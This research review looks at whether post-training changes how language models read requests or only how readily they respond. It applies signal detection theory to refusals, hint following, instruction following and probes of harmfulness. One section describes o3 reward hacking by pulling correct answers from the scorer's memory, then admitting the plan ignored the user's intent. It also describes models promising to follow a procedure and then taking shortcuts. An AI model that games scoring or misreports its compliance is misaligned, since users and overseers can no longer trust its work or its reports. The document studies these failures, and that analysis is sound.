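| | Before training | After matching the shifted model | After training on correct answers |
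|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | a = 0.47, τ = +2.33 | a = 0.55, τ = −2.11 | a = 1.09, τ = −0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | a = 0.75, τ = +1.88 | a = 0.73, τ = +0.86 | a = 1.22, τ = +0.18 |
| gemma-3-12b | a = 0.36, τ = +2.17 | a = 0.35, τ = +0.30 | a = 1.56, τ = −0.41 |
| Mistral-24B | a = 0.59, τ = +3.47 | a = 0.42, τ = +0.19 | a = 1.16, τ = +0.08 |

Matching the shifted model moved the criterion towards acting in all four cases but did not significantly change sensitivity. Training on correct answers raised sensitivity and also moved the criterion.

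Dong and colleagues chose how far to shift each model so that its sensitivity would stay about the same, so the first result is partly built into the method. A further test bounded the change in slope within 0.12 for only two of the four models, so the slope may have changed modestly in the other two. When they reversed the wording, most of the shift turned out to be a stronger preference for Yes. But something broader seems to have changed in the two models they checked further, because the criterion in those models also shifted on tasks with no Yes or No answer, and it shifted more than it did after training that only favoured the word Yes.

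Training can change how readily a model acts without much effect on how well it can tell when to act. Dong and colleagues present their result as an existence proof, and it doesn't show that ordinary post-training works the same way.

The gain from training on correct answers did not carry over to other benchmarks, so it is less impressive than it looks in the table. On those benchmarks, sensitivity rose in some models and fell in others, and training on shuffled answers had effects of similar size. If the models had become generally better at judging when to act, some of the gain should have appeared there too, although knowing more about humidifiers may not help with other decisions.

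### System prompts and unreliable hints

Refusals show a similar pattern when researchers change a model's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) kept the users' requests the same and tested 13 models with system prompts that each stressed one of eight priorities, such as answering, refusing or asking for clarification. Each priority had prompts at three levels of detail, from vague lines such as "Be safety-first when responding" to explicit rules with instructions for uncertain cases.

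The kind of prompt had a much larger effect on the criterion (c) than on sensitivity (d'). Partial eta squared, the share of variation a factor explains after setting aside what the other factors explain, was 0.286 for the criterion and 0.080 for sensitivity. The average c was 0.30 for prompts that stressed refusing and 0.55 for prompts that stressed answering, and the difference was in the same direction in every model. More detailed prompts also made models refuse more readily, lowering c from 0.51 to 0.36, but had no significant effect on d'.

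To limit costs, Gupta and Tanwisuth tested the three strongest models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) on only 28 to 30 requests each. The pattern also held in the other ten models alone, which they tested on 850 requests.

A more basic problem is that the sensitivity measure counts any response to a harmful request other than a refusal as a miss. If a model recognises the harm and offers a safe alternative instead of refusing, its d' falls even though it read the request correctly. Gupta and Tanwisuth acknowledge that they did not directly measure whether models recognise harmful requests. They also varied prompts, not training, so their experiment shows that a model's willingness to refuse can change a great deal with fixed weights, but it doesn't show what post-training usually changes.

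One study examines consistency training, which teaches a model to answer the same way with and without a user's suggestion. The training is meant to stop models from switching to an answer because the user suggests it, which they often do. Since suggestions are sometimes right, the training could make a model better at judging them, or it could just make the model follow fewer of them. In signal detection terms, following a correct suggestion is a hit and following a wrong one is a false alarm. Better judgment should mainly reduce false alarms, whereas a stricter criterion for following suggestions should reduce both hits and false alarms.

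Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with four versions of consistency training. They then added a hint, such as "I believe the answer is B", to questions the models had answered wrongly without one. Before training, the models followed both correct and wrong hints on more than half of these questions. After training, they followed far fewer of either kind, and the drops were about equal. The drop for correct hints minus the drop for wrong hints ranged from −2 to +7 percentage points across the four versions.

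Gupta and colleagues report these drops but not d' and c, and equal drops in percentage points can still change d'. The test is also hard, because a model that can't answer a question may be unable to tell whether a hint about it is right. Still, the training clearly did not make the models more selective. This is probably because a model can satisfy every training objective by ignoring all hints, and about 80% of the hints in the training data were wrong. Two variants that took account of whether each hint was correct did not solve the problem, because they preserved more of the influence of both correct and wrong hints.

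"A stricter criterion" only partly describes the change, though. The training data always placed the hint before the question, and the effect was usually much weaker when the hint came after the answer options. A general reluctance to follow hints should not depend so much on where they appear.

### How a change in perception can move the criterion

Witt, Taylor and colleagues show in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases* that a change in c without a change in d' doesn't imply that only the response policy has changed. Psychologists have often made that inference about people.

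Witt and colleagues' main example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer with outward-pointing tails at its ends than with inward-pointing ones. The tails change how the line looks, not how people choose to describe it. Witt and colleagues simulated observers who classified lines of 5 cm and 7 cm as short or long. The tails raised or lowered the perceived length by 13%, and the observers always answered "long" if a line seemed longer than 6 cm. Although this decision rule stayed the same, the illusion changed c but not d'. When Witt and colleagues simulated a change in the decision rule instead, they got similar values of d' and c.

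This happens because c measures the threshold relative to the two curves. If every line looks 0.8 cm longer, an observer who keeps the 6 cm rule will answer "long" exactly as often as one who sees the lines accurately but uses a 5.2 cm rule.

The same is true of refusals. Let harmless requests give an average of m₀ units of evidence of harm and harmful ones an average of m₁, with a standard deviation of 1 for both, and let k be the threshold for refusing. Then z(H) = m₁ − k and z(FA) = m₀ − k, so

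d' = m₁ − m₀

c = k − ½(m₀ + m₁).

Lowering the threshold by half a unit has the same effect on c as raising both averages by half a unit, and neither affects d'. Either shift could therefore explain the change in the worked example.

| | Average evidence, harmless | Average evidence, harmful | Threshold | False alarms | Hits | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 31% | 69% | 1.0 | 0 |
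| After, if the bar for refusing fell | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 84% | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| After, if all requests look more harmful | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 84% | 1.0 | −0.5 |

In one case, the model interprets "How do I kill a stuck process?" as before but refuses on weaker evidence of harm. In the other, it interprets every request, including this one, as more harmful and applies the same standard for refusing. As in the rewriting example, more test requests of the same kinds would not distinguish the two cases. The results on system prompts are ambiguous in the same way, since an instruction to be "safety-first" might lower the threshold for refusing or might make the model interpret requests as more dangerous.

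This problem also occurs in real experiments on people. When two beeps accompany a single flash of light, people often report two flashes, and there is strong evidence from other methods that they really see two. Witt and colleagues calculated from published accuracy scores that d' was about 0.83 with one beep and 0.73 with two, while c differed greatly. Anyone relying on these numbers alone would wrongly conclude that the beeps affected only what people reported.

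Witt and colleagues describe one exception. If a manipulation can change how the signal looks but can't affect trials without a signal, a perceptual bias moves only the signal curve and therefore changes d'. If c changes while d' stays the same, the change must come from the decision. This requires trials in which the signal is truly absent. A harmless request doesn't qualify because it still contains words, such as "kill", that a model may treat as evidence of harm. Training that makes those words look more harmful will therefore move both curves.

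Psychologists have tried to get around the problem with reaction times and confidence ratings. One proposal uses a drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up from a starting point until it reaches a boundary for one response or the other. Under this proposal, a change in the starting point indicates a change in the decision, and a bias in the rate of buildup indicates a change in perception. Another is to find the stimulus at which people are slowest and least confident, since a shift in that point supposedly indicates a change in perception.

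In *Signatures proposed to index perceptual effects emerge in a purely cognitive task*, Chen and Rahnev tested both proposals in a task where cues could change what people decided but not how the stimulus looked. The 85 participants saw a number, such as 138, and judged which of two overlapping ranges it came from. Beforehand, a cue told them which range was likelier or which would earn more points.

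Both supposed signs of a perceptual change appeared anyway. In all three experiments, the cues biased the rate at which evidence built up. They also moved the point of lowest confidence. In one experiment, that point was 144 with a cue for the lower range and 109 with a cue for the higher one. The reaction-time results were weaker, with a significant shift in only one experiment, which used cues about likelihood.

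These results don't transfer directly to language models, but researchers may well propose similar signs of a changed reading, such as a change in a model's stated confidence. Following Chen and Rahnev's approach, they could test such a sign by creating a change that can only be one of policy and checking whether the sign appears. One candidate is the model in which Dong and colleagues only raised the score of the word Yes by a fixed amount.

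Chen and Rahnev also point to two methods that have worked better with people. One compares cues given before and after the stimulus, since a later cue can't change what someone has already seen. Researchers could similarly place an instruction before or after a request. In most language models, later text can't affect the internal states at earlier tokens, although it can affect how the model uses those states. This comparison works for prompts but not for training, which changes how the model processes the whole input.

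The other method asks people to reproduce a line they have just seen. The Müller-Lyer illusion affects the length of the line they produce, while rewards and expectations do not. For a language model, the equivalent is a different task that depends on the same reading of the instruction.

### What a shift in each measure licenses

If c shifts while d' stays the same, the model responds more often or less often than before, but its responses don't distinguish the two kinds of request any better. That counts against the claim that training taught the model to tell them apart, unless two changes happened to cancel out. The shift in c doesn't show whether the model's interpretation of the requests or its response policy changed.

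A shift in d' rules out more explanations, because under the theory's assumptions neither a lower threshold nor an equal change in how harmful every request looks can produce it. But d' can also shift without a change in the reading. Suppose the model in the worked example keeps its original reading and threshold, but on half of all requests it ignores both and refuses or complies at random. It now refuses 59.5% of harmful requests and 40.5% of harmless ones, and its d' falls from 1.0 to about 0.5. Training that removed this randomness would double d' by changing only the coupling.

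Measured sensitivity can change without any training. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether three models could distinguish their correct answers to factual questions from their incorrect ones. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, changed both sensitivity and the criterion. This is partly because temperature affects both a model's answers and its confidence in them.

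Dong and colleagues found that letting models reason before answering raised sensitivity in models with four billion parameters or fewer. For Qwen3-1.7B, the slope rose from 0.04 to 0.42. Reasoning mainly made several larger models more likely to act. One could describe the small models' gain as better understanding of the situation or as better use of what they already understood, but reasoning did not change their weights.

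d' can also change when sensitivity hasn't, because its formula assumes that the two curves have the same spread. After Dong and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to match its shifted version, its d' on one outside benchmark rose by 0.72. They used the probabilities behind its answers to calculate the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen case for acting scores higher than a randomly chosen case against. The AUC had fallen by about 0.01, so the model was no better at telling the cases apart. Its d' rose only because the criterion had moved and the curves had different spreads.

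Graded scores therefore give a safer comparison than counts of yes and no. *Represented but misread* uses them to compare base and tuned models that are given the same prompt and judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text. It computes sensitivity as √2 · z(AUC), which doesn't depend on the model's decision criterion. To test whether signal detection theory fits the models, the study also varies the order of the answer options and the stated share of AI texts, both of which should change the criterion but not the sensitivity. If sensitivity changes too, the theory describes that model poorly.

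Sensitivity can also be negative in this study, which means that a model rates AI texts as less AI-like than human ones. Moving the threshold can't reverse the order of the ratings, but a reversed order doesn't prove that the model misread the texts, because a response policy could reverse a correct reading. To investigate further, researchers can compute d' for both the model's answers and a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal states.

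A rise in d' is better evidence that the model's understanding of the instruction has changed if the rise also appears in graded scores, persists when the required form of response changes, and extends to requests the training did not cover.

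## Testing the reading through tasks the training did not touch

Researchers can change the required form of response by giving the model a second task that depends on the same reading of the instruction. This again assumes that training did not change the model's policy for that task. Suppose that, after training, a model more often rewrites a paragraph in response to "Can you make this shorter?". Researchers could then run five kinds of test.

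| Test | If the reading changed | If only the response policy changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ask what the user wants | The model answers "a rewrite" more often | Its answers stay the same |
| Show a shortened paragraph and ask which of several instructions produced it | It picks "Can you make this shorter?" more often | Its choices stay the same |
| Compare the probabilities of two descriptions of the request | "The user wants an edit" gains on "The user has a question" | The comparison stays the same |
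| Reword the request | Rewriting also rises for "Could you trim this?" | Rewriting may rise only for the trained wording |
| Measure a side effect that the model isn't asked about | Words to do with editing become likelier in a later task | No change |

### Restating the request

In *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave 22 models short dialogues, each with two possible replies. When someone asks "Are you going to the gym?", a colleague might say "Yes, I've been slacking off lately and need to catch up" or "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" The models had to explain what the speaker intended by each reply and why someone might prefer it to the other. GPT-4.1 then scored each explanation out of ten against a reference that GPT-4o had written and three annotators had approved.

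Base models with seven or eight billion parameters scored about 6 on average, and DPO versions generally scored 8 or more. In direct comparisons, GPT-4.1 preferred explanations from the DPO version of OLMo 2 7B to those from the base version in 89.2% of cases.

Better understanding of speakers would raise these scores, but so would practice at writing explanations, and preference training rewards text that a judge likes. For OLMo 2 32B, the judge preferred the base version to the SFT version in 56.7% of cases, and the DPO version to the SFT version in 92.3%. If these preferences reflected only understanding, SFT would have made the model slightly worse at understanding speakers, and DPO would have more than reversed the loss. It seems more likely that the models' writing changed. Human ratings agreed fairly well with GPT-4.1's, so the gains aren't specific to one judge, but people may also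 reward a well-organised explanation.

The base models' scores are more informative than the rise, because a score of 6 without post-training suggests that these models already had much of the ability to work out a speaker's intentions.

A restatement is a trained response, so it is weak evidence of understanding when it agrees with the model's behaviour. Post-training sometimes shapes both in the same reply, as when a model learns to write "Here is a shorter version of your paragraph" before each rewrite. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) estimated that slightly under 10% of the responses in LIMA, a set of 1,030 supervised fine-tuning examples, begin by rephrasing the instruction. A restatement that stays the same while behaviour changes is better evidence of a change in policy, unless the model's restatements were already correct nearly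 every time.

### Choosing among candidate instructions

A multiple-choice test keeps the quality of a model's writing out of the score. Moon, Seo and colleagues (*Find the Intention of Instruction*, 2024) showed models a text and four instructions, and asked which instruction had produced the text. A model can fail by choosing the wrong instruction or by not choosing at all, for instance if it starts writing a poem that one of the four instructions requests. The researchers therefore reported how often a model chose correctly, how often it chose any of the four, and how often it was correct when it did choose.

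When the wrong options were selected at random, Mistral 7B chose the correct option out of four in only 48% of cases. It chose any option in just 53% of cases, but was right in 89% of those. Llama 2 7B chose an option more often, in 61% of cases, but was right in only 58% of those. Most of Mistral's failures were therefore failures to choose an option, while Llama also often chose a wrong one.

The accuracy of a model's choices should change if training changed how well it matches instructions to texts. If training changed only its habit of answering anything that looks like an instruction, the main change should be in how often it makes a choice at all. Moon and colleagues count a failure to choose as a failure to understand the user's intention. They may be right, but a model could also recognise the task and still follow the embedded instruction out of habit.

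How often models made a choice also depended heavily on wording. Averaged over all models and conditions, they chose in 54% of cases with the worst of 16 phrasings of the task and 80% with the best. The accuracy of their choices varied less, from 70% with the worst phrasing to 77% with the best. Researchers who compare models at different stages of training using only one phrasing could easily mistake a reaction to that phrasing for a change in understanding.

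Accuracy among the choices can mislead too, because training may change which cases it covers. If a tuned model starts choosing in difficult cases where it previously wrote a poem, its accuracy may fall although it understands instructions as well as before. Some wrong choices also have little to do with the instructions. In a harder version, the candidates made the same main request but differed in details such as a word limit. GPT-4o chose one of the four 98% of the time but was right in half of those cases. It may have understood every word limit but been unable to count the words. The study tested only models that were already tuned, so it offers a method for studying training but no evidence about what training changes.

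*Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) gives small models instructions that conflict with the usual task, but still scores their outputs against the usual correct answers. A high score shows that the model can do the usual task but did not follow the new instruction. The model may have failed to detect the change in the instruction, or detected it and done the usual task anyway.

### Ranking responses by probability

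Like Hu and Levy, researchers can compare the probabilities a model gives to different strings instead of asking it for a judgment. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) considers the possibility that prompted judgments draw on factual knowledge about language, separate from the knowledge a model uses to produce sentences. If so, training could improve a model's judgments about language without changing how it processes language, or the reverse.

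Hewitt and colleagues applied a similar test to instructions. They checked whether a model assigned a higher probability to a good response written for a given instruction than to a good response written for a different, randomly chosen instruction. The test works for base models because it only compares the two probabilities, so both can be tiny. Base Llama 2 7B ranked the right response higher in 80.4% of cases, and the instruction-tuned version did so in 77.4%. For an early OLMo model, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. By this measure, the base models were at least as good at matching responses to instructions, although they rarely produced a suitable response.

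Hewitt and colleagues then tried to make base models follow instructions without ordinary instruction tuning. One method trained the model on LIMA's responses with the instructions removed. Another trained it on a single narrow task. A third left the weights unchanged and multiplied the model's next-word probabilities by those from three hand-written rules. A judge model compared the answers with those of an ordinary instruction-tuned version, so a 50% win rate would mean equal quality.

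| Change to Llama 2 7B | Win rate against the instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4% |
| Training on responses only | 43.3% |
| Training on maths word problems | 23.7% |
| Training on poems | 22.9% |
| Training on chess games | 2.1% |
| Three hand-written rules | 24.4% |

Training on responses alone can teach a model what good responses look like, but it provides no examples of which response belongs to which instruction, so the model must have learned most of that mapping in pretraining. Instructions rephrased at the start of responses could have revealed some of the mapping, but when Hewitt and colleagues removed most of these rephrasings from the data, OLMo's win rate barely changed.

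A new mapping also doesn't easily explain the poetry model, which learned only to write poems from titles yet gave ordinary answers to ordinary questions. The chess model instead answered nearly everything with a chess game. It would be odd to conclude that it read a question about the names of US states as a request for chess moves, but its answers can't rule that out.

The rules are the clearest case. They gradually raise the probability of ending the response, change the probabilities of 15 words by fixed amounts, and penalise words the response has already used. None of them depends on the instruction. The weights stay the same, so the network computes the same internal states for a given prompt as before. The reading of the prompt therefore can't have changed, and the improvement must come from the response policy.

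These results show that a model can start following instructions without a change in its readings, but not that ordinary tuning leaves those readings unchanged. The instruction-tuned model still beat the rule-based one in about three quarters of comparisons, and better readings could account for part of that advantage. Training on responses or poems also changes the weights, so it may have altered how the model interprets instructions.

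The ranking test is too coarse to show whether tuning changed a model's understanding of instructions. A randomly chosen alternative is usually about another topic, so a model can often reject it without understanding what the instruction asks for. After "Can you make this shorter?", the test would never compare a rewritten paragraph with "Yes, the middle two sentences add little", because both are about the right paragraph. Equal average scores for the base and tuned models could also hide changes on individual requests. Llama 2's pretraining data may also have included instruction data, in which case its "base" version had already had some tuning. OLMo's developers did not intentionally include such data, and its results were similar.

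These were small models tuned on about a thousand examples. Current post-training uses far more data and adds reinforcement learning, so it has more opportunity to change how a model interprets requests.

### Rewording the request

Fierro, Li and Søgaard (2024) found in *Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?* that tuning often makes a model less sensitive to wording. There would be no obvious reason for this if tuning only made good responses more likely. They compared LLaMA 7B with ten versions tuned on different instruction datasets. With three wordings of the instruction for a general knowledge test, the gap between the best and worst accuracy was 1.6 percentage points for the base model and between 0.2 and 1.1 for the tuned ones. On paraphrased factual statements, such as "X was born in Y" and "X is originally from Y", the base model gave the same answer 81.9% of the time.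 The tuned models ranged from 80.5% to 84.8%, and most were more consistent than the base model.

Fierro and colleagues tested whether these gains arise because tuned models are better at recognising that two wordings ask for the same thing. They looked at how the models recalled facts. In "X was born in", the relation (place of birth) is the closest thing to what the query asks for. They found the layers where information about the relation seemed strongest and checked whether the representations of paraphrases were more alike there after tuning. On average they were not, but recall of facts about the subject, X, improved. A model can therefore become more consistent by recalling more about the subject, without understanding the question any better.

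This is evidence against a changed reading, but it is not strong, because the similarity between two internal states is a crude measure of whether they represent the same relation, and completing a factual statement is very different from following a request.

A response policy can also make a model's responses consistent across paraphrases. A model that shortens every text it sees will respond the same way to every paraphrase of "Can you make this shorter?". The test therefore needs similarly worded messages that mean something else, such as "Is this shorter than the last draft?".

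In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) damaged the instructions in the training data by deleting, shuffling, replacing, inserting or misspelling words. Llama 3.1 8B scored 66.0% on the general knowledge test after training only on damaged instructions and 65.8% after training on clean ones. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, it scored 66.2% after training on damaged instructions and 63.0% after training on clean ones. Alajrami and colleagues suggest that models may not need to understand an instruction fully to learn from it.

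The knowledge test can't show much about this, though, because the untuned model also scored 65.8%. The test's prompts included five worked examples, so even a model that ignored the instruction could infer the task. Many of the damaged instructions, such as "Rewrite the givdn paragraphu", were still easy to understand.

### Implicit measures

Psychologists sometimes study what people think without asking them, by measuring side effects such as priming, in which seeing a word changes how someone processes it later. In *Automatic or Controlled?*, Ren and Wang (2026) tested priming in 15 base and tuned models with up to 14 billion parameters. The models classified words such as "tiger" and "bus" as living or nonliving. Each of 182 target words appeared four times, with 1 to 15 other words between appearances. Ren and Wang subtracted the log-probability of the wrong label from that of the right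 one and measured how much the difference grew with repetition.

In the seven base models, repetition increased the preference for the right label by 5.04 to 6.89, regardless of how many words came in between. The effect was weaker in most of the eight tuned models, and in five of them it clearly shrank as the gap grew. In two tuned models, repetition made the right label relatively less likely. Ren and Wang describe this as a shift from automatic processing, which a word triggers regardless of context, to controlled processing, which depends on context. People fell in between, since repetition always helped them but helped less after a longer gap.

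Other experiments support the idea that the tuned models use earlier text differently. When Ren and Wang replaced the earlier answers with dots, repeated words still helped the base models a little (+0.70 on average) but hurt the tuned ones (−2.36). They also disabled the ten attention heads (components that fetch information from earlier tokens) most closely linked to priming. This cut the effect of repetition from 6.89 to 2.62 in base Llama 3, but only from 2.05 to 1.97 in the tuned version.

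This counts against the idea that tuning only changes how a model speaks. But it doesn't show that tuned models read requests, or even individual words, differently. The text before each repeated word contained the right answer from its previous appearance, and hiding those answers removed about 85% of the base models' gain, which suggests that they were mostly copying. A tuned model that had learned to avoid repetition would copy less, even if it understood every word as before. Ren and Wang leave this explanation open. Most tuned models still paid extra attention to earlier appearances of the word, but the amount of attention no longer predicted the size of the effect, which looks more like a change in how attention relates to the effect than a change in reading.

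*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence of a changed reading. It tested the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 70B on two kinds of question about racial stereotypes. The explicit questions had the model say how far it agreed with statements such as "black" is related to "revolver". The implicit ones had it match "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet". Agreement with the explicit stereotypes fell from 49.6% in the base model to 8.1% in the tuned one. But the tuned model was more biased on the implicit task, linking "black" with the negative word 91.4% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the base model. Random matching would give 50%.

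Sun and colleagues argue that the tuned model reads "black" as a colour in the implicit task, so it doesn't apply the caution it learned about race. The rate hardly changed, from 91.4% to 93.6%, when they added words that made colour the obvious topic, but it fell to 38.5% when they used names such as DeShawn and Jake. If they are right, some of the 91.4% may reflect the fact that revolvers are often black rather than racial bias.

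A change in policy could produce the same pattern. The tuned model might still read "black" as it did before, but have learned to avoid such associations only after an unmistakable cue, such as a name. To test this, Sun and colleagues took a smaller Llama 3 model's internal state for "black" or "white" and inserted it into a prompt asking whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. The result favoured colour when the state came from the tuned version and was close to balanced when it came from the base version. Replacing the tuned model's states with ones from the text "Race: black and white" reduced the implicit bias from 97.3% to 71.2%.

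Together, these results are fairly good evidence that post-training changed how the model reads an ambiguous word. That change doesn't fully explain the bias, since nearly half of the excess over 50% remained. The inserted states may have carried a signal for caution as well as a racial reading.

### Different prompts for base and tuned models

Many base models barely function in a chat format, so a poor result may be due only to the format. One of Hewitt and colleagues' rules lowered the probability of the angle bracket, which base models tended to copy from the formatting, and of words such as "I" and "Should", with which they often began a mistaken refusal. Some of the increase from 2.4% to 24.4% may therefore come from correcting problems that the prompt caused.

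Fierro and colleagues tried to avoid this by giving each model a prompt that suited it, so the base and tuned models received different text. Ren and Wang put only the tuned models' prompts in a chat template. They showed that, for Llama 3, the difference between base and tuned models held across three wordings of the task, but the tuned model was prompted with the template every time. A template may well change how a model uses a long list of earlier answers, because it presents the list as a user's message rather than a document to continue.

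Yu and colleagues used one template at every stage. It was designed to get useful answers from base models, but it may suit some stages better than others. A better design would test both the base and tuned models in plain text and in the chat template. If the tuned model's priming still faded over longer gaps in plain text, the chat template could not be the explanation. Including an easy task in each format would also help researchers tell when a model had failed because of the format.

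### When the report and the action disagree

A model's report of what it was asked to do is more useful when it conflicts with what the model did. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, reported such conflicts in OpenAI's o3 (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025). One task asked o3 to write a fast program. Instead, o3 wrote code that found the correct answer in the scoring system's memory and returned it. METR then asked whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" all 10 times.

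So o3 could tell that the plan wasn't what the user wanted, at least when asked. A general habit of confessing doesn't explain this well, because on some other tasks where it had cheated, o3 reliably answered that its actions matched the user's intentions. Asking the same question about honest solutions would be a useful further check.

The answers don't prove that o3 had this reading while it was writing the code. The question may have prompted it to consider the user's intention for the first time. METR also says models may treat such tasks as games in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge. On another task, telling o3 to solve it as intended or not to cheat had almost no effect, and o3 still cheated in most runs. This makes it less likely that o3 hadn't considered what the user wanted. METR suspects the cheating comes from reinforcement learning, which reinforces whatever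 earns a high score, but it did not compare o3 with a checkpoint from before that training.

*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) reports a starker conflict that is harder to interpret. When a user told Claude Sonnet 4 to open each file individually, it agreed in all ten sessions, then took a shortcut every time. But a model can promise to "read each file individually" by repeating the user's words, so the promise is weak evidence of how it understood the instruction. Across six models, compliance rose from zero to 75% when Shin removed the tool that made the shortcut possible, which shows that the models could often follow the procedure. Shin blames training that rewards what models write without checking what they do, but the main experiments vary the prompts and tools, not the training.

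A model can also work out the right action in writing and then take another. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, asked Gemma 2 27B to choose repeatedly among buttons with unknown rewards. They told it to use a standard rule that gives extra credit to buttons it has rarely tried, and to write out the calculation before each choice. The calculation gave the right button 87% of the time. In those cases, the model still chose the best button among those it had already tried 58% of the time, and chose the button it had calculated to be right only 21% of the time.

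This model clearly had the information it needed, so the problem was how it used that information. Schmied and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train smaller versions on reasoning the models had generated themselves, and these versions explored more and received more reward. But the figures on calculation and choice come from the 27B model, so we can't tell from them whether training improved the smaller models' calculations or made them act on their calculations more often.

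*STOCKTAKE* (2026) tries to measure separately how much money an agent loses by missing a shift in demand and how much it loses by noticing the shift but still placing the wrong order. The benchmark compares the agent with a reference that receives the same information and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, because a reference given the true demand would mix the two losses. It also records how long the agent takes to recognise a shift and how often it acts on a correct diagnosis. Taking these measurements before and after training could show whether the agent had become better at diagnosis or only at acting on it, provided that the diagnosis it writes down is the one it acts on.

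## Probing: what the model's internal states still carry after training

Researchers probe a model by recording its internal states as it processes a request, then testing whether a simple classifier can recover some property of the request from them, such as whether it is harmful. This method doesn't rely on the model's own account of the request. If a model refuses less after training, researchers can compare probes from before and after to check whether its states still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

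### Frozen and refitted probes

To fit a linear probe, researchers pick a layer and a token position and run several hundred labelled requests through the model. Each request produces a vector x, which contains several thousand numbers in a typical model. They usually rescale these numbers so that none dominates just because its values are large. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then finds the weights w and offset b that best separate the two groups. The probe's score for a request is

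w · x + b,

the weighted sum of the numbers plus the offset. If harmful requests had the positive label, a score above zero means that the probe classifies the request as harmful. The researchers then measure how well the scores separate harmful from harmless requests that they didn't use for fitting, usually with the AUC or d'.

After further training, researchers can apply the old probe unchanged to the new model's states (a frozen probe) or fit a new probe to those states (a refitted probe). Suppose the first number in the state vector was high for harmful requests before training, and the second number is high for them instead afterward. A frozen probe that relied on the first number will fail, while a refitted probe will work as well as before. If the later layers now also use the second number instead of the first, the model may treat every request exactly as before.

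| Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The model still encodes the property in the old way |
| Fails | Works | The information is still there, but the model encodes it differently |
| Fails | Fails | The information is gone from this position, or only a more complex probe could recover it |

A frozen probe that still works after training is stronger evidence of stability than a refitted probe that works, because the frozen probe wasn't adapted to the new model. If the frozen probe fails, that is only weak evidence that the model understands the instruction differently, unless a refitted probe also fails.

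### Harmfulness after fine-tuning on harmless data

Chat models often refuse fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless data. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) used frozen probes to find out why. Before fine-tuning, for example, Llama 3.1 8B refused to explain how to rob a bank. After training on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, it began its answer with a plan for the robbery, but after the same amount of training on maths word problems, it still refused. The Alpaca version may have stopped recognising the request as harmful, or it may have recognised the harm and answered anyway.

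Cao and colleagues fine-tuned eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on five datasets: two of general instructions and one each of coding instructions, maths problems and medical exam questions. Most runs used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them, while the other 18 trained all the weights. With three random seeds for each combination, this produced 138 fine-tuned models. A judge model labelled their answers to 288 harmful requests. Compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the models, all but three of which were trained on the general or coding instructions.

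The researchers fitted probes to each original chat model at the last token of the request and at the last token of the chat template, just before the model begins its answer. They froze the probes and applied them to the fine-tuned models. Their main measure, retention, is the probe's d' after fine-tuning divided by its d' before, so a retention of 1 means the probe separates harmful from harmless requests as well as it did before fine-tuning.

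| | Request's last token | Template's last token |
|---|---|---|
| Median retention where refusal weakened | 1.03 | 0.38 |
| Median retention where it did not | 1.01 | 0.87 |
| Rank correlation between retention and the rise in compliance | 0.16 | −0.87 |
| Harmful requests missed at the old threshold, where refusal weakened | at most 3% | 39% (median) |

At the request's last token, retention was between 0.97 and 1.13 in every fine-tuned model, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests. At the template's last token, every fine-tune that weakened refusal had lower retention than every fine-tune of the same model that didn't.

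Retention alone would not show a change that made every request look equally less harmful, because d' would stay the same. But the scores at the request did not fall much. On a scale where 0 is the original model's average for harmless requests and 1 is its average for harmful ones, the harmful requests that fine-tuned models answered had a median score of 0.95.

At the template's last token, those requests had a median score of 0.39, compared with 0.62 for the harmful requests that the models still refused. Harmless requests stayed at 0. So just before a model answered a harmful request, its state had become more like its state for a harmless one. The score doesn't fully determine the response, though. After the Alpaca training, Llama's score for a request about growing antibiotic-resistant bacteria fell from 0.97 to 0.30 at this position, but the model still refused.

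These results suggest that fine-tuning changed the response policy and left the models' representation of harmfulness largely intact. The state at the template's last token did change, but it seems to reflect the model's tendency to refuse more than the content of the request. In the original models, the probe at that position flagged 47% to 83% of a set of harmless requests written to look harmful, which chat models tend to refuse, while the probe at the request flagged only 1% to 6% of them. This difference fits earlier evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

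The loss at the template's last token also appeared early. In a subset of runs that ended with weakened refusal, median retention at that token had fallen to 0.50 after 25 of the 200 training steps, close to its final 0.45. By then, compliance had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points. This timing would be expected if the changed state contributed to the extra compliance, but it doesn't establish a cause.

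### Could the probe be at fault?

Training on answers changes the model's state at the template's last token, from which it produces its first word, so any frozen probe might get worse there. To test this, Cao and colleagues also froze a probe for a property unrelated to harm, whether a request was longer than usual. Its median retention was 0.99 at the request. At the template's last token, it was 0.72 where refusal held and 0.58 where it weakened. Part of the loss there is therefore not specific to harmfulness, but the harmfulness probe lost much more than the length probe where refusal weakened and less where it held.

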